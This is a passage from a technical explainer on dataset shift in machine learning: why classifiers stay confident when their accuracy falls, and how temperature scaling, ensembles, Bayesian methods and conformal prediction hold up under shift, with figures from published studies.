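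There are also exceptions. In a dataset of breast-tissue slides, models that were 95% accurate at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at a new one. With two possible answers, 50% is no better than guessing. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue. The variation remained after averaging over ten training runs, so a developer who relied on the line to predict accuracy at the new hospital would have been badly misled. On the wildlife photographs, the line explained 88% of the variation for networks that had first learned from ImageNet but only 54% for networks trained from scratch, so the second group seems to follow the line only loosely.

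### What web-scale training changed

If more data from the same source only moves a model along the line, a developer who wants to do better needs different data. Miller and colleagues found that this sometimes works. On wildlife photographs, networks first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from the others. On satellite images they were more accurate but stayed on the same line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied camera angles may have taught the networks something useful for new wildlife cameras but irrelevant to pictures taken from directly overhead.

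CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million images and their captions, collected from the web. It can classify a photograph by comparing it with a written description of each category, so it needs no training on ImageNet. Its developers, Radford and colleagues, compared it with an older network that had the same ImageNet accuracy, 76.2%. On ImageNetV2, the older network scored 64.3%, almost exactly what the formula above predicts, and CLIP scored 70.1%. On ObjectNet, the older network scored 32.6% and CLIP scored 72.3%.

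This improvement was large but not uniform. Miller and colleagues tested two versions of CLIP on a remake of CIFAR-10, and both were only slightly above the line. Some of the advantage can also disappear when a developer adapts a pre-trained network to a task. Miller and colleagues cite parallel work in which networks became more accurate during this fine-tuning but moved back towards the line.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from an ability to handle unfamiliar images. CLIP's 400 million web training images presumably include many objects in odd positions and settings, so ObjectNet may have been less unfamiliar to CLIP than to a network trained only on ImageNet. The source of the improvement may not matter to a user whose deployment data resemble something on the web, but images from a new type of hospital scanner may not.

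### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Standard training can still produce a model whose high average accuracy hides much lower accuracy on some kinds of images. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) used Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background usually, but not always, matches the kind of bird. A network trained in the standard way had high average accuracy but was right only 57.3% of the time on the worst combination of bird and background. Accuracy on the worst combination rose to 80.8% when Kumar rebalanced the training data with an automatic method for finding the exceptions, and to 85.8% with correct labels for every combination. The images therefore contained enough information for a much better result than standard training achieved.

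Kumar also suggests that the network fails because it learns a shared rule for the many images in which the background matches the bird, but fits each exception individually. Small changes to the input flipped its predictions on the exceptions far more often than on the other images, which supports this account. Fitting exceptions individually would explain how a network can do well on those in its training set and still fail on new ones.

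Spurious features also make the drop in accuracy harder to predict. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods that estimate a model's accuracy on new, unlabeled data. The methods failed on datasets divided into groups by a strong spurious feature, but worked reasonably well on another dataset that the researchers grouped without such a feature.

Models that combine vision and language are also vulnerable to spurious features. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion, on images in which a spurious feature points to the wrong answer. As the training set covered more kinds of spurious feature, both models improved on kinds it did not include. They also became less accurate on ordinary images. The researchers suggest that some of the models' original accuracy may have come from shortcuts, in which case removing the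 shortcuts would lower it.

Both models are small by the standards of 2026, and Waterbirds is an artificial test, so these results don't show how much accuracy the largest current systems lose. That loss has also become harder to measure, because ImageNetV2 and WILDS depend on knowing which data a model was trained on. Outside researchers usually cannot tell whether a test image is new to a model trained on much of the public web.

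## Why do models stay confident when they are wrong?

Several mechanisms can keep a model's confidence high when its accuracy drops. Some follow mathematically from how classifiers work, and researchers have proposed others to explain experimental results.

The simplest reason is that a trained model is a fixed function, so the same input always gives the same output. If a new treatment changes a patient's outlook but not their record, which is a form of concept shift, the model's prediction and confidence stay the same. Confidence often stays high even when the inputs do change, but the reasons are less obvious.

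### No option for "none of these"

A classifier computes a raw score z for each of its K classes. Most neural networks then turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

P(k|x) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

The sum runs over all K known classes, so their probabilities always add up to 1. A classifier with only the labels "cat" and "dog" must therefore divide all the probability for a photograph of a fox between those two labels. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the term "closed-set assumption" for the usual premise that test data come from the training distribution.

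Softmax also discards information, because its output depends only on the differences between scores. If a photograph scores 3 for cat and 1 for dog, the model is 88% confident that it shows a cat. If the scores are −7 and −9, which may mean that the photograph shows little sign of either animal, the model is still 88% confident that it shows a cat.

Softmax rules out the answer "neither", but it doesn't explain high confidence. The model could give the fox 50% for each animal, and a model with 1,000 classes could have a top probability as low as 0.1%. A developer could therefore reject every input whose top probability is below some threshold. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), by Bendale and Boult, reports that this helps somewhat but does not solve the problem of "fooling images", which people can't recognise but networks classify with high confidence.

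Low confidence is also ambiguous, because a single softmax probability does not distinguish between causes of uncertainty. An even split between cat and dog could mean that the picture is too blurred to tell which animal it shows, or that it shows something the model has never encountered, such as a fox. Uncertainty that comes from a lack of data is called epistemic. More training data would reduce it, but would not make a blurred picture clearer.

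### What happens far from the training data

Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input:

z_k = ⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% when almost any input is multiplied by a larger and larger number. This multiplication moves the input away from the origin along a straight line. The network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and is linear within each one. Because the regions are convex, the line can't return to a region it has left, so it must eventually stay in one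 of them. From then on, the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing, and confidence rises with it.

The theorem's one condition is that no two classes have the same weights v_k within a region. If the two leading classes did, the gap between their scores would stay constant. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very mild, because a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it unless its output was constant.

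Suppose there are two classes, the line has already reached its last region, and the constants a_k are equal. If the score gap is 2, confidence is 88%. Twice as far along the line, the gap is 4 and confidence is 98%. Five times as far, the gap is 10 and confidence exceeds 99.99%. Confidence rises because the input is larger, even though it is no better an example of its class. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all scores by the same constant, increases the distance at which the model reaches a given confidence but does not prevent the rise.

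Not every classifier behaves this way. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, whose scores depend on how close an input is to the training examples, gives every class nearly the same probability when the input is far from all of those examples.

The theorem is less relevant to photographs because it requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values have a fixed range, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1, so a photograph may never reach the outer regions where the theorem applies. Other inputs can become very large by accident. For example, if someone enters a temperature in Fahrenheit into a model trained on Celsius, a fever of 40 becomes 104.

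A network can still be highly confident about images whose pixel values are within the permitted range. Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random-noise images until a network was 99.9% confident. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median multiplier was 8.1, which put most values outside the permitted range. When the researchers replaced those values with the nearest permitted ones, the network was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of the images. However, a camera would rarely produce such images, because most of their pixel values are at the maximum.

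The results for ordinary images from other collections are more relevant to deployment. The table shows the average confidence of four networks after standard training.

| Training images | New images of the same kind | Images from other collections | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.1% | 49.2–82.1% | 46.3% |
| House numbers | 98.0% | 72.2–73.2% | 72.0% |
| Ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 94.9% | 73.8–80.0% | 82.5% |
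| 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | 75.1% | 53.1–59.2% | 61.4% |

Confidence fell in every case, but not nearly enough. The lowest possible confidence is 10% for the first three networks and 1% for the last. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images would also have accepted 67% to 78% of the images from each of the other collections.

Some newer designs avoid the unlimited growth in confidence. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation prevents it. Layer normalisation rescales a network's internal values separately for each input, so the scores stay within limits however large the input is. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values using averages from the training data, does not prevent the growth. Most language models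 use layer normalisation or something similar, so the theorem does not apply to them directly, but the limits may still be wide enough to allow 99.9% confidence.

A network trained to be unsure about a collection of unusual examples can still be confident about inputs far from its training data. In a small artificial example, Rashid and colleagues found that such a network's confidence first fell with distance from the training data and then rose again. They propose adding an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. Its score grows with the square of the network's internal features, while the other scores grow only in proportion to them, so a ReLU network almost always assigns inputs far enough from the training data to the extra class. This guarantee does not cover closer inputs, and the method depends on training with suitable examples of unfamiliar inputs.

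### Training that continues after accuracy levels off

A model can be overconfident even before the data change. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Raising p from 90% to 99% cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010, even though the answer was already right.

Once a network classifies every training example correctly, doubling all its scores would leave its answers unchanged but lower the loss on every example, so training tends to keep widening the gaps between scores. On new data the network gets some answers wrong, and the wider gaps make it more confident in those answers too. Experiments are needed to measure how large this effect is in practice.

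In 2017, Guo and colleagues drew attention to the overconfidence of modern neural networks. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same overconfidence in image classifiers and a language model. In one experiment, a ResNet-50 was trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training data). At epoch 40, its accuracy was still low and its calibration was poor. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was lowest around epoch 60, then rose for the rest of training while accuracy improved only slightly.

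To see which predictions had changed, Xie and colleagues divided the images according to the network's confidence at epoch 60. The network stayed highly confident about the images it had been sure of and gradually became almost as confident about those it had been unsure of, so its confidence no longer usefully distinguished easy cases from difficult ones.

They then trained networks with a penalty for moving too far from the early network's predictions and internal features. This cut the final ECE on CIFAR-10 from 3.36% to 0.54%, with nearly the same accuracy (94.6% in both cases). When they used a later network as the reference, the ECE was 2.14%, which supports the view that further training removed information the early network held. High accuracy therefore did not require such high confidence, at least in this experiment.

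Overconfidence from training can become much worse after a shift. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on easy science questions. On new questions of that kind, its accuracy was 92.8% and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 6.5%. On questions that test common sense, its accuracy was 72.1% and its ECE was 25.4%. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, these figures imply that its average confidence fell only from about 99% to about 97%, while its accuracy fell by more than 20 points.

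With the penalty, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 1.7% on the science questions and 12.5% on the common-sense questions. The penalty roughly halved the ECE after the shift, but the ECE still rose sharply, so overconfidence from training can't be the whole explanation.

### Familiar features in unfamiliar things

The familiarity hypothesis is one explanation for high confidence about new kinds of objects. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns to detect features that help separate them, such as whiskers or floppy ears, but it may never learn to detect features that only foxes have. A fox can then affect the scores only through the features it shares with cats and dogs. If it shares few of them, the scores will be low and confidence will usually fall, but if it shares many, the network may be as confident as it would be about a real dog.

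On this account, a network's confidence falls when familiar features are missing, but not when new ones are present. This leads to two kinds of mistake. A cat half hidden behind a sofa may get low confidence although nothing about it is new. And if a photograph shows an ordinary car next to a kind of vehicle the network has never seen, the car supplies all the usual features, so confidence stays high and the new vehicle goes undetected.

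In the paper that proposed the hypothesis, new kinds of object activated fewer features strongly than known kinds did, and missing familiar features accounted for most of the drop in scores. This is good evidence for the image classifiers tested, but it does not prove that every network works this way.

New objects that closely resemble known ones should be the most dangerous. In *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, Lang (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for networks' tendency to mistake such objects for familiar ones with high confidence. The results of Hein and colleagues fit this pattern. Their digit classifier had an average confidence of 82% on handwritten letters, 65% on pictures of clothing and 49% on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. Some of its confidence about letters is understandable because an O looks like a zero, but labelling a letter as a digit is still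 an error.

Spurious features could have the same effect. The skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, for example, might confidently misdiagnose a harmless mole with ink around it, because the ink is a familiar feature.

### Class frequencies from the training data

Confidence can also be wrong when every input resembles the training data. After label shift, a classifier's output still reflects the old class frequencies, as the spam filter's did.

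A hypothetical diagnostic model gives only a positive or negative result. It detects 90% of people who have a disease and clears 90% of those who don't. Half of the people in its training data had the disease, so it gives every result 90% confidence. A hospital then uses it on a population in which 5% have the disease.

| Per 1,000 people | Training, 50% ill | Deployment, 5% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, positive result | 450 | 45 |
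| Healthy, positive result | 50 | 95 |
| Healthy, negative result | 450 | 855 |
| Ill, negative result | 50 | 5 |
| Positive results that are right | 90% | 32% |
| Negative results that are right | 90% | 99.4% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

In deployment, only 45 of the 140 positive results are right, but the model still gives each of them 90% confidence. The same arithmetic applies to any model whose error rates within each class stay the same.

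Neither accuracy nor the usual ECE would reveal the problem. All 1,000 results have 90% confidence and 900 of them are right, so the ECE is zero. The overconfidence in positive results and the underconfidence in negative ones cancel out. A hospital would find the error only if it checked the two kinds of result separately.

### When confidence falls as it should

There is also evidence that networks often become more cautious on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to drift towards a constant output, close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that prediction matches the class frequencies in the training data, so with ten equally common classes, the network would drift towards giving each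 a probability of 10%.

Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, with shifts that included damaged images, sketches of everyday objects and skin images of patients from other countries. To measure the size of each shift, they trained a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training data. The more easily it could do so, the closer the main network's predictions were to the constant. The pattern held for several types of network, including a small language model that classified product reviews. The evidence from the reviews is weaker because they kept only the new reviews that the model had classified wrongly, and models are often less confident about their errors even without a shift.

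They also looked for the cause. A network passes its input through successive layers, each of which multiplies the values it receives by weights and adds constants called biases. Features of unfamiliar inputs matched the weights poorly, so the signal from the input weakened in the later layers. The output then depended mostly on the biases, which by themselves produced predictions close to the class frequencies in the training data. This fits the familiarity hypothesis, since an input without familiar features would produce a weak signal.

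Kang and colleagues proved parts of this explanation, but only for simplified ReLU networks with two classes. In these networks, the signal becomes weak if an input's internal features fall outside a narrow set of directions. They hypothesize that the features of unfamiliar inputs usually do fall outside this set, and their experiments support this.

They also report exceptions. When they altered images of digits to mislead a classifier, the signal became stronger and the predictions moved away from the constant. The same happened when they added specks of noise to photographs of faces and used a network to estimate age. The network predicted higher ages as the noise increased, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Blurring the same photographs had the opposite effect, and the predictions drifted towards the constant as expected.

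A network's predictions can drift towards the constant prediction and still be too confident. In Hein and colleagues' table, the CIFAR-10 network was less confident about images from other collections, as Kang and colleagues would predict, but its average confidence was still at least 73.8%, compared with the 10% it would have if it treated all ten classes as equally likely.

The constant prediction may not be cautious either. If 99% of the patients in the training data were healthy, the best prediction without seeing a scan is "healthy" with 99% confidence. A network that moved towards that prediction would confidently label a patient healthy even if it could not interpret the scan. Caution on unfamiliar inputs therefore depends partly on how balanced the training classes were.

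The findings of Hein and colleagues and Kang and colleagues are compatible because "far from the training data" means different things in the two papers. Hein and colleagues scale up an input without limit, which strengthens the signal inside a ReLU network. Kang and colleagues mostly change what an image shows or how clearly it shows it, while keeping its pixel values in the normal range, which usually weakens the signal.

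| Change | What confidence tends to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The right answers change but the inputs do not | Stays the same | Certain, because the model is fixed |
| Only the class frequencies change | Stays the same for any given input | Certain, by arithmetic |
| Numerical inputs grow far beyond their training range | Approaches 100% in ReLU networks without layer normalisation | Theorem |
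| Images become damaged or unusual | Falls, but often too little | Experiments, with a proof for simplified networks |
| New objects closely resemble known ones | Stays high | Experiments and the familiarity hypothesis |
| Someone designs inputs to raise confidence | Can reach almost 100% | Experiments |

The earlier results for Whisper do not fit this table well. Whisper made the most confident errors under the heaviest noise, where it should have made few if unfamiliar inputs always led to caution. This may be because Whisper predicts each token partly from the text it has already produced. That text can be familiar even when the audio is not, so a fluent but invented sentence could keep confidence high. The experiment did not test this explanation.

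## Which uncertainty estimates hold up under shift?

Several methods can bring a network's confidence closer to its accuracy on new data from the training distribution. Since 2019, researchers have tested how well these methods work after a shift. Calibration usually gets worse with all of them, but much more with some than with others.

### Four ways to produce a confidence score

**Temperature scaling** divides a trained network's raw scores by a constant T before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The developer chooses the T that makes the correct answers in a held-out set most likely. If a network scores "cat" four points above "dog", its confidence is 98%. With T = 2, the gap shrinks to two points and the confidence to 88%, but the answer is still "cat".

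**Dropout sampling** runs the same input through a network many times, switching off a different random set of units each time, and averages the resulting probabilities. If the runs predict different classes, the average is spread over those classes and confidence is low.

**A Bayesian neural network** has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one value for each. The developer picks a starting distribution, called the prior, which the training data then narrow. To make a prediction, the network averages the outputs from sets of weights drawn from the narrowed distribution. Calculating that distribution exactly is impractical for large networks, so researchers use approximations such as stochastic variational inference (SVI), which usually treats each weight as an independent normal variable.

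**An ensemble** averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. If three networks give "cat" probabilities of 95%, 90% and 10%, the ensemble's probability for "cat" is 65%.

Dropout sampling, Bayesian networks and ensembles are all meant to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. Many networks fit the same training data about equally well, but their predictions may differ on an input unlike those data. If every member of an ensemble has learned the same spurious feature, however, they will all make the same confident error. Temperature scaling corrects the average overconfidence on a held-out set and applies the same correction to every later input, without measuring how much networks' predictions differ.

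How developers build an ensemble also affects its uncertainty estimates. In medical imaging, many reuse the networks left over from cross-validation, each trained on a different part of the data. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) compared these with networks trained independently on all the data. The two kinds of ensemble outlined structures in medical images about equally well, but the independently trained networks were better calibrated and better at flagging failures. Cross-validation networks disagree partly because they were trained on different cases, so their disagreement is a less direct measure of epistemic uncertainty.

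### The 2019 comparison

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran what they believed was the first large-scale comparison of these methods under dataset shift. They tested plain networks, temperature scaling, dropout sampling, SVI and ensembles of ten, as well as cheaper versions of dropout and SVI that vary only a network's last layer. The data came from three main areas:

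- **Images.** They rotated and moved handwritten digits, and damaged CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs in 16 ways at five intensities, which gave 80 altered versions of each test set.
- **Text.** A network learned to sort newsgroup posts into ten topics. They then gave it posts on ten other topics and text from an unrelated collection.
- **Advertising.** A network learned from 37 million records to predict whether someone would click on an online advertisement. To imitate categories that appear and disappear over time, they replaced some of the values with random ones.

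They used several measures because a model can have a perfect ECE and still be useless. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the true values, 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A model that gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10% scores 0.02 if the animal is a cat and 1.62 if it is a dog. A low score requires predictions that are accurate and suitably confident. They also measured negative log-likelihood, which penalises confident errors very heavily. For inputs that belong to none of the known classes, they measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many classes.

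The table gives the ECE across the altered versions of each test set. The upper quartile is the ECE that a quarter of the versions exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Advertising, median | Advertising, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
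| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.116 |
| Dropout, last layer | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 | 0.100 | 0.136 |
| SVI | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| SVI, last layer | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 | 0.127 | 0.162 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the shift grew, for every method tested. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary and mildly corrupted test images but fell behind as the corruption increased. On the advertising data, its median Brier score was 0.391, worse than the uncorrected network's 0.385. Good calibration on ordinary test data was therefore a poor guide to calibration after a shift.

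Ovadia and colleagues conclude that ensembles performed best on most measures. In the table, their advantage in ECE is largest on badly damaged images. But dropout had a slightly lower median ECE than ensembles on CIFAR-10, and the lowest ECE on the advertising data. A lower ECE did not always mean better predictions. On ImageNet, dropout had a much lower median ECE than the plain network but a worse Brier score (0.754 against 0.733). The ensemble was best on both measures, with a Brier score of 0.667.

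An ensemble of ten has ten times as many weights as one network, so its advantage might have come from size alone. To check this, Ovadia and colleagues trained single networks with twice as many filters (the units that detect patterns in an image). The wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated under medium or heavy damage. Larger ensembles, of up to 50 members, did somewhat better, but five members provided most of the benefit. An ensemble of five needs five times the computing and storage of a single network. Dropout sampling also needs repeated predictions but stores only one network.

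On handwritten digits, SVI had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images, but it was the best method under large shifts and made far fewer confident errors. This advantage did not carry over to larger problems. SVI did poorly on the advertising data, and Ovadia and colleagues found it difficult to get working on ImageNet or in the text model. Varying only the last layer also helped little, and on text it made confident errors more often than the plain network. A likely reason is that the earlier layers stay fixed, so every sample relies on the same features.

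Inputs from unknown classes were difficult for every method. Most of the digit classifiers made confident predictions on letters. Only ensembles had consistently higher entropy on newsgroup posts about new topics than on posts about familiar ones. Classifiers trained on DNA from ten classes of bacteria were also tested on a mixture of those classes and 60 others. Ensembles again did best, but fewer than 65% of their predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right.

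### How Bayesian averaging can make predictions worse

Izmailov and colleagues (2021) showed in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that averaging over many possible weights can do worse than a single network on unfamiliar inputs, although it seems a natural way to deal with them. The problem comes from weights that the training data leave undetermined.

Suppose 100 pixels around the border of a scan are black, with value 0, in every training image. The network multiplies these pixels by weights, but the products are always zero, so the training data do not constrain those weights. Ordinary training often includes a penalty on large weights, which pushes these unused weights to zero. A Bayesian network instead keeps the full range of values that the prior allows.

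Now suppose a fault turns all 100 pixels white, with value 1. The ordinary network's output doesn't change, because the weights on those pixels are zero. In the Bayesian network, each draw of the weights adds the sum of 100 random numbers to the signal. If the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 1, the sum has a standard deviation of 10, which can easily exceed the signal from the rest of the image.

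Averaging over many draws does not necessarily cancel this noise. A ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the noise raises its average output. Suppose the rest of the scan contributes 0.5 to one such unit's input, and the score for "tumour" is the unit's output minus 1. The ordinary network gives "tumour" a probability of 38%, so it predicts "no tumour". The Bayesian average is about 60%, so it predicts "tumour". Its low confidence is appropriate, but if the patient is healthy, averaging has made the prediction wrong.

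The same can happen with any combination of inputs that is constant in training, such as two readings that always add up to 100. An ensemble largely avoids the problem if its members are trained with the penalty, because each member then has weights close to zero where the data provide no information.

### Pre-training and a margin of underconfidence

The networks in the 2019 comparison were all trained from scratch. Many developers now start with a foundation model, already trained on very large and varied data, and fine-tune it for their own task. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches by training 420 classifiers on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as mammograms from other scanners, tissue slides with different stains and wildlife photographs from other places.

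The fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated on both ordinary and shifted data, whichever correction the researchers used. Another test suggested that this was due to their earlier training, not their size. Ensembles of three classifiers were also better calibrated than single classifiers, as in 2019, and ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results overall.

Roschewitz and colleagues found that the most effective correction for a single classifier was temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on held-out images plus some pictures of textures, about one for every ten images. This worked at least as well as a more complex method designed for dataset shift. The textures had nothing to do with mammograms or tissue slides, so they could not have provided any information specific to the shift. Temperature scaling adjusts only one constant, so the textures presumably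 worked by raising it, which lowers confidence on every input. This helped after a shift, when the classifiers would otherwise have been overconfident, but it often made calibration worse on data that had not shifted.

A similar margin may help explain why ensembles do well. An ensemble's confidence can never exceed the average confidence of its members. If the members are calibrated and the ensemble is more accurate than they are on average, it must be underconfident overall. A shift then has to use up this margin before the ensemble becomes overconfident. This fits Roschewitz and colleagues' finding that temperature scaling each member before averaging gave better calibration after a shift, while scaling the finished ensemble, which removes the margin, often gave better calibration on ordinary data. Adding textures often made ensembles worse, perhaps because it lowered their confidence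 too far.

Some recent image models are underconfident without any correction. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three of them (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older designs. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 0.094. An older model, the Vision Transformer, was less accurate (81.8%) but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038. On Recht and colleagues' ImageNetV2 photographs, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the recent models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. The recent models started out underconfident, so when the shift raised confidence relative to accuracy, the two moved closer together. That rise was also smaller in the recent models, so their initial underconfidence explains only part of their advantage.

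ECE can fall under a shift even when users get no warning that the model is making more errors. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every level, its figures imply an average confidence of about 77% on ordinary photographs. Suppose a shift lowered its accuracy to 77% while its confidence scores stayed the same. Its ECE could fall almost to zero, even though it would make 23 errors in every 100 predictions instead of 14. Underconfidence makes the scores safer to rely on without making them more sensitive to a shift.

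Temperature scaling can remove this protection. Correcting an underconfident model requires a T below 1, which raises confidence on every input. This reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary photographs from 0.094 to 0.016, but it raised EVA's ECE by 0.034 on images with the heaviest damage. The same may have happened to the advertising model in the 2019 comparison, although Ovadia and colleagues do not report the value of T.

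Hekler and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on medical images. On damaged pictures of skin lesions, ECE rose with the error rate, as it usually does, for every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. Hekler and colleagues suggest that the models' robustness on ImageNet came mainly from training on vast amounts of similar data, not from their design. This doesn't contradict the benefit of pre-training that Roschewitz and colleagues found on medical images, because they compared pre-trained models with networks trained from scratch, whereas all of Hekler and colleagues' medical models were pre-trained on ImageNet. A pre-trained model can become less calibrated after a shift and still be better calibrated than one trained from scratch.

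### Satellite images under cloud

Pre-training on similar images does not guarantee good calibration. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image models, about half of them pre-trained on satellite or aerial images. They left each model unchanged and trained only a simple final layer to classify the images. Then they added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity.

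On clear images, the satellite models and the general-purpose ones were about equally accurate and well calibrated. Moderate cloud (level 3 of 5) reduced the models' average accuracy from 84% to 34%. ECE rose to 0.400 for the satellite models and to 0.241 for the general-purpose ones.

Temperature scaling did not help, leaving ECE under cloud at 0.403 for the satellite models and 0.251 for the general-purpose models. All the models were already well calibrated on clear images, so the fitted constants were probably close to 1 and had little effect on the cloudy ones. There was also no useful way to choose a model in advance, because the models' ranking by ECE on clear images was almost unrelated to their ranking under cloud (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order).

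Ensembles helped only partly. For one satellite model, Prithvi, an ensemble lowered the ECE by 0.026 under moderate cloud but raised it by 0.027 under the heaviest. These results may differ from Roschewitz and colleagues' because the two groups built their ensembles differently. Roschewitz and colleagues combined whole classifiers, often of different designs, whereas Lehmann and colleagues combined five final layers that all received the same features from one unchanged model. If cloud makes those features misleading, all five members are likely to be wrong together. The last-layer methods in the 2019 comparison had the same limitation.

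Another method replaces the final layer with a Gaussian process, a distribution over possible functions. As with the textures, this improved calibration under shift but worsened it on unshifted data. The ECE roughly halved under heavy cloud but rose from about 0.036 to 0.108 on clear images.

The reason the satellite models did worse than the general-purpose ones is less clear. Many developers leave cloudy pictures out of the training data, but this can't fully explain the gap, which also appeared under blur and noise. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the training procedure may matter. General-purpose models often learn from images with artificial blur and colour changes, while many satellite models learn mostly from cropped, flipped or partly hidden ones. The two groups also differ in size and design, so the study can't separate these explanations. The study also used artificial cloud,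 and fine-tuning the whole model might have given different results.

Like the 2019 comparison, the recent studies found that a temperature fitted only to ordinary data is unreliable after a large shift. Their results on pre-training differ mainly because they tested different kinds. Pre-training seems to help most when it covers the kind of variation the model later encounters.

### Sets of answers with a guarantee

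Conformal prediction gives a set of answers rather than one answer with a probability. The set contains the correct answer with a chosen frequency, such as 90%, which is called the method's coverage. The coverage holds even if the underlying model is badly calibrated, as long as the new cases resemble the ones used to set up the method.

The usual version works as follows:

1. Take n labelled cases that the model did not train on.
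2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. For 90% coverage, use the score in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new case, include every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 cases, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.8, the set for a new patient contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%. The set might contain one diagnosis for a clear case and three for an unclear one.

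The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. The new patient's score is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The 90% is an average over patients, so coverage could be 95% for one group and 45% for another.

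Dataset shift breaks exchangeability. If a model becomes confidently wrong on new data, it gives many correct answers a very low probability. The scores of those answers then exceed the old threshold, so the prediction sets leave them out. The sets may also stay small, so they look as informative as before.

Changing how a model runs can have the same effect even if the data stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small language models on four sets of questions and classification tasks. They ran the models under 12 combinations of temperature and the numerical precision of the stored weights. Temperature here divides the model's scores, as in temperature scaling, but operators often choose it for other reasons.

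Coverage fell most on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. The models ran with 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5, and the target coverage was 90%.

| Dataset | Coverage, threshold set with the same settings | Average coverage, different settings | Coverage, worst settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

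On the fourth dataset, MobileActions, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target. The fall to 64% is also specific to a low temperature. Mean coverage on MMLU-Pro with mismatched settings was 84.2% when Doula and Mühlhäuser averaged over all four temperatures at which the models might run.

A low temperature is risky because it makes probabilities more extreme. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model scores the correct one two points below the wrong one. At a temperature of 2, the correct answer gets a probability of 27%, so a prediction set that includes every answer above 20% would contain it. At a temperature of 0.5, its probability is only 1.8%, and the set would leave it out.

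The questions and correct answers came from the same distribution throughout, so this was not dataset shift. But it shows that a guarantee applies to a whole system, including its settings. Doula and Mühlhäuser restored the target coverage in nearly all cases by setting a separate threshold for each combination and using the highest, though this made the sets larger. An operator can do this only for combinations tested in advance.

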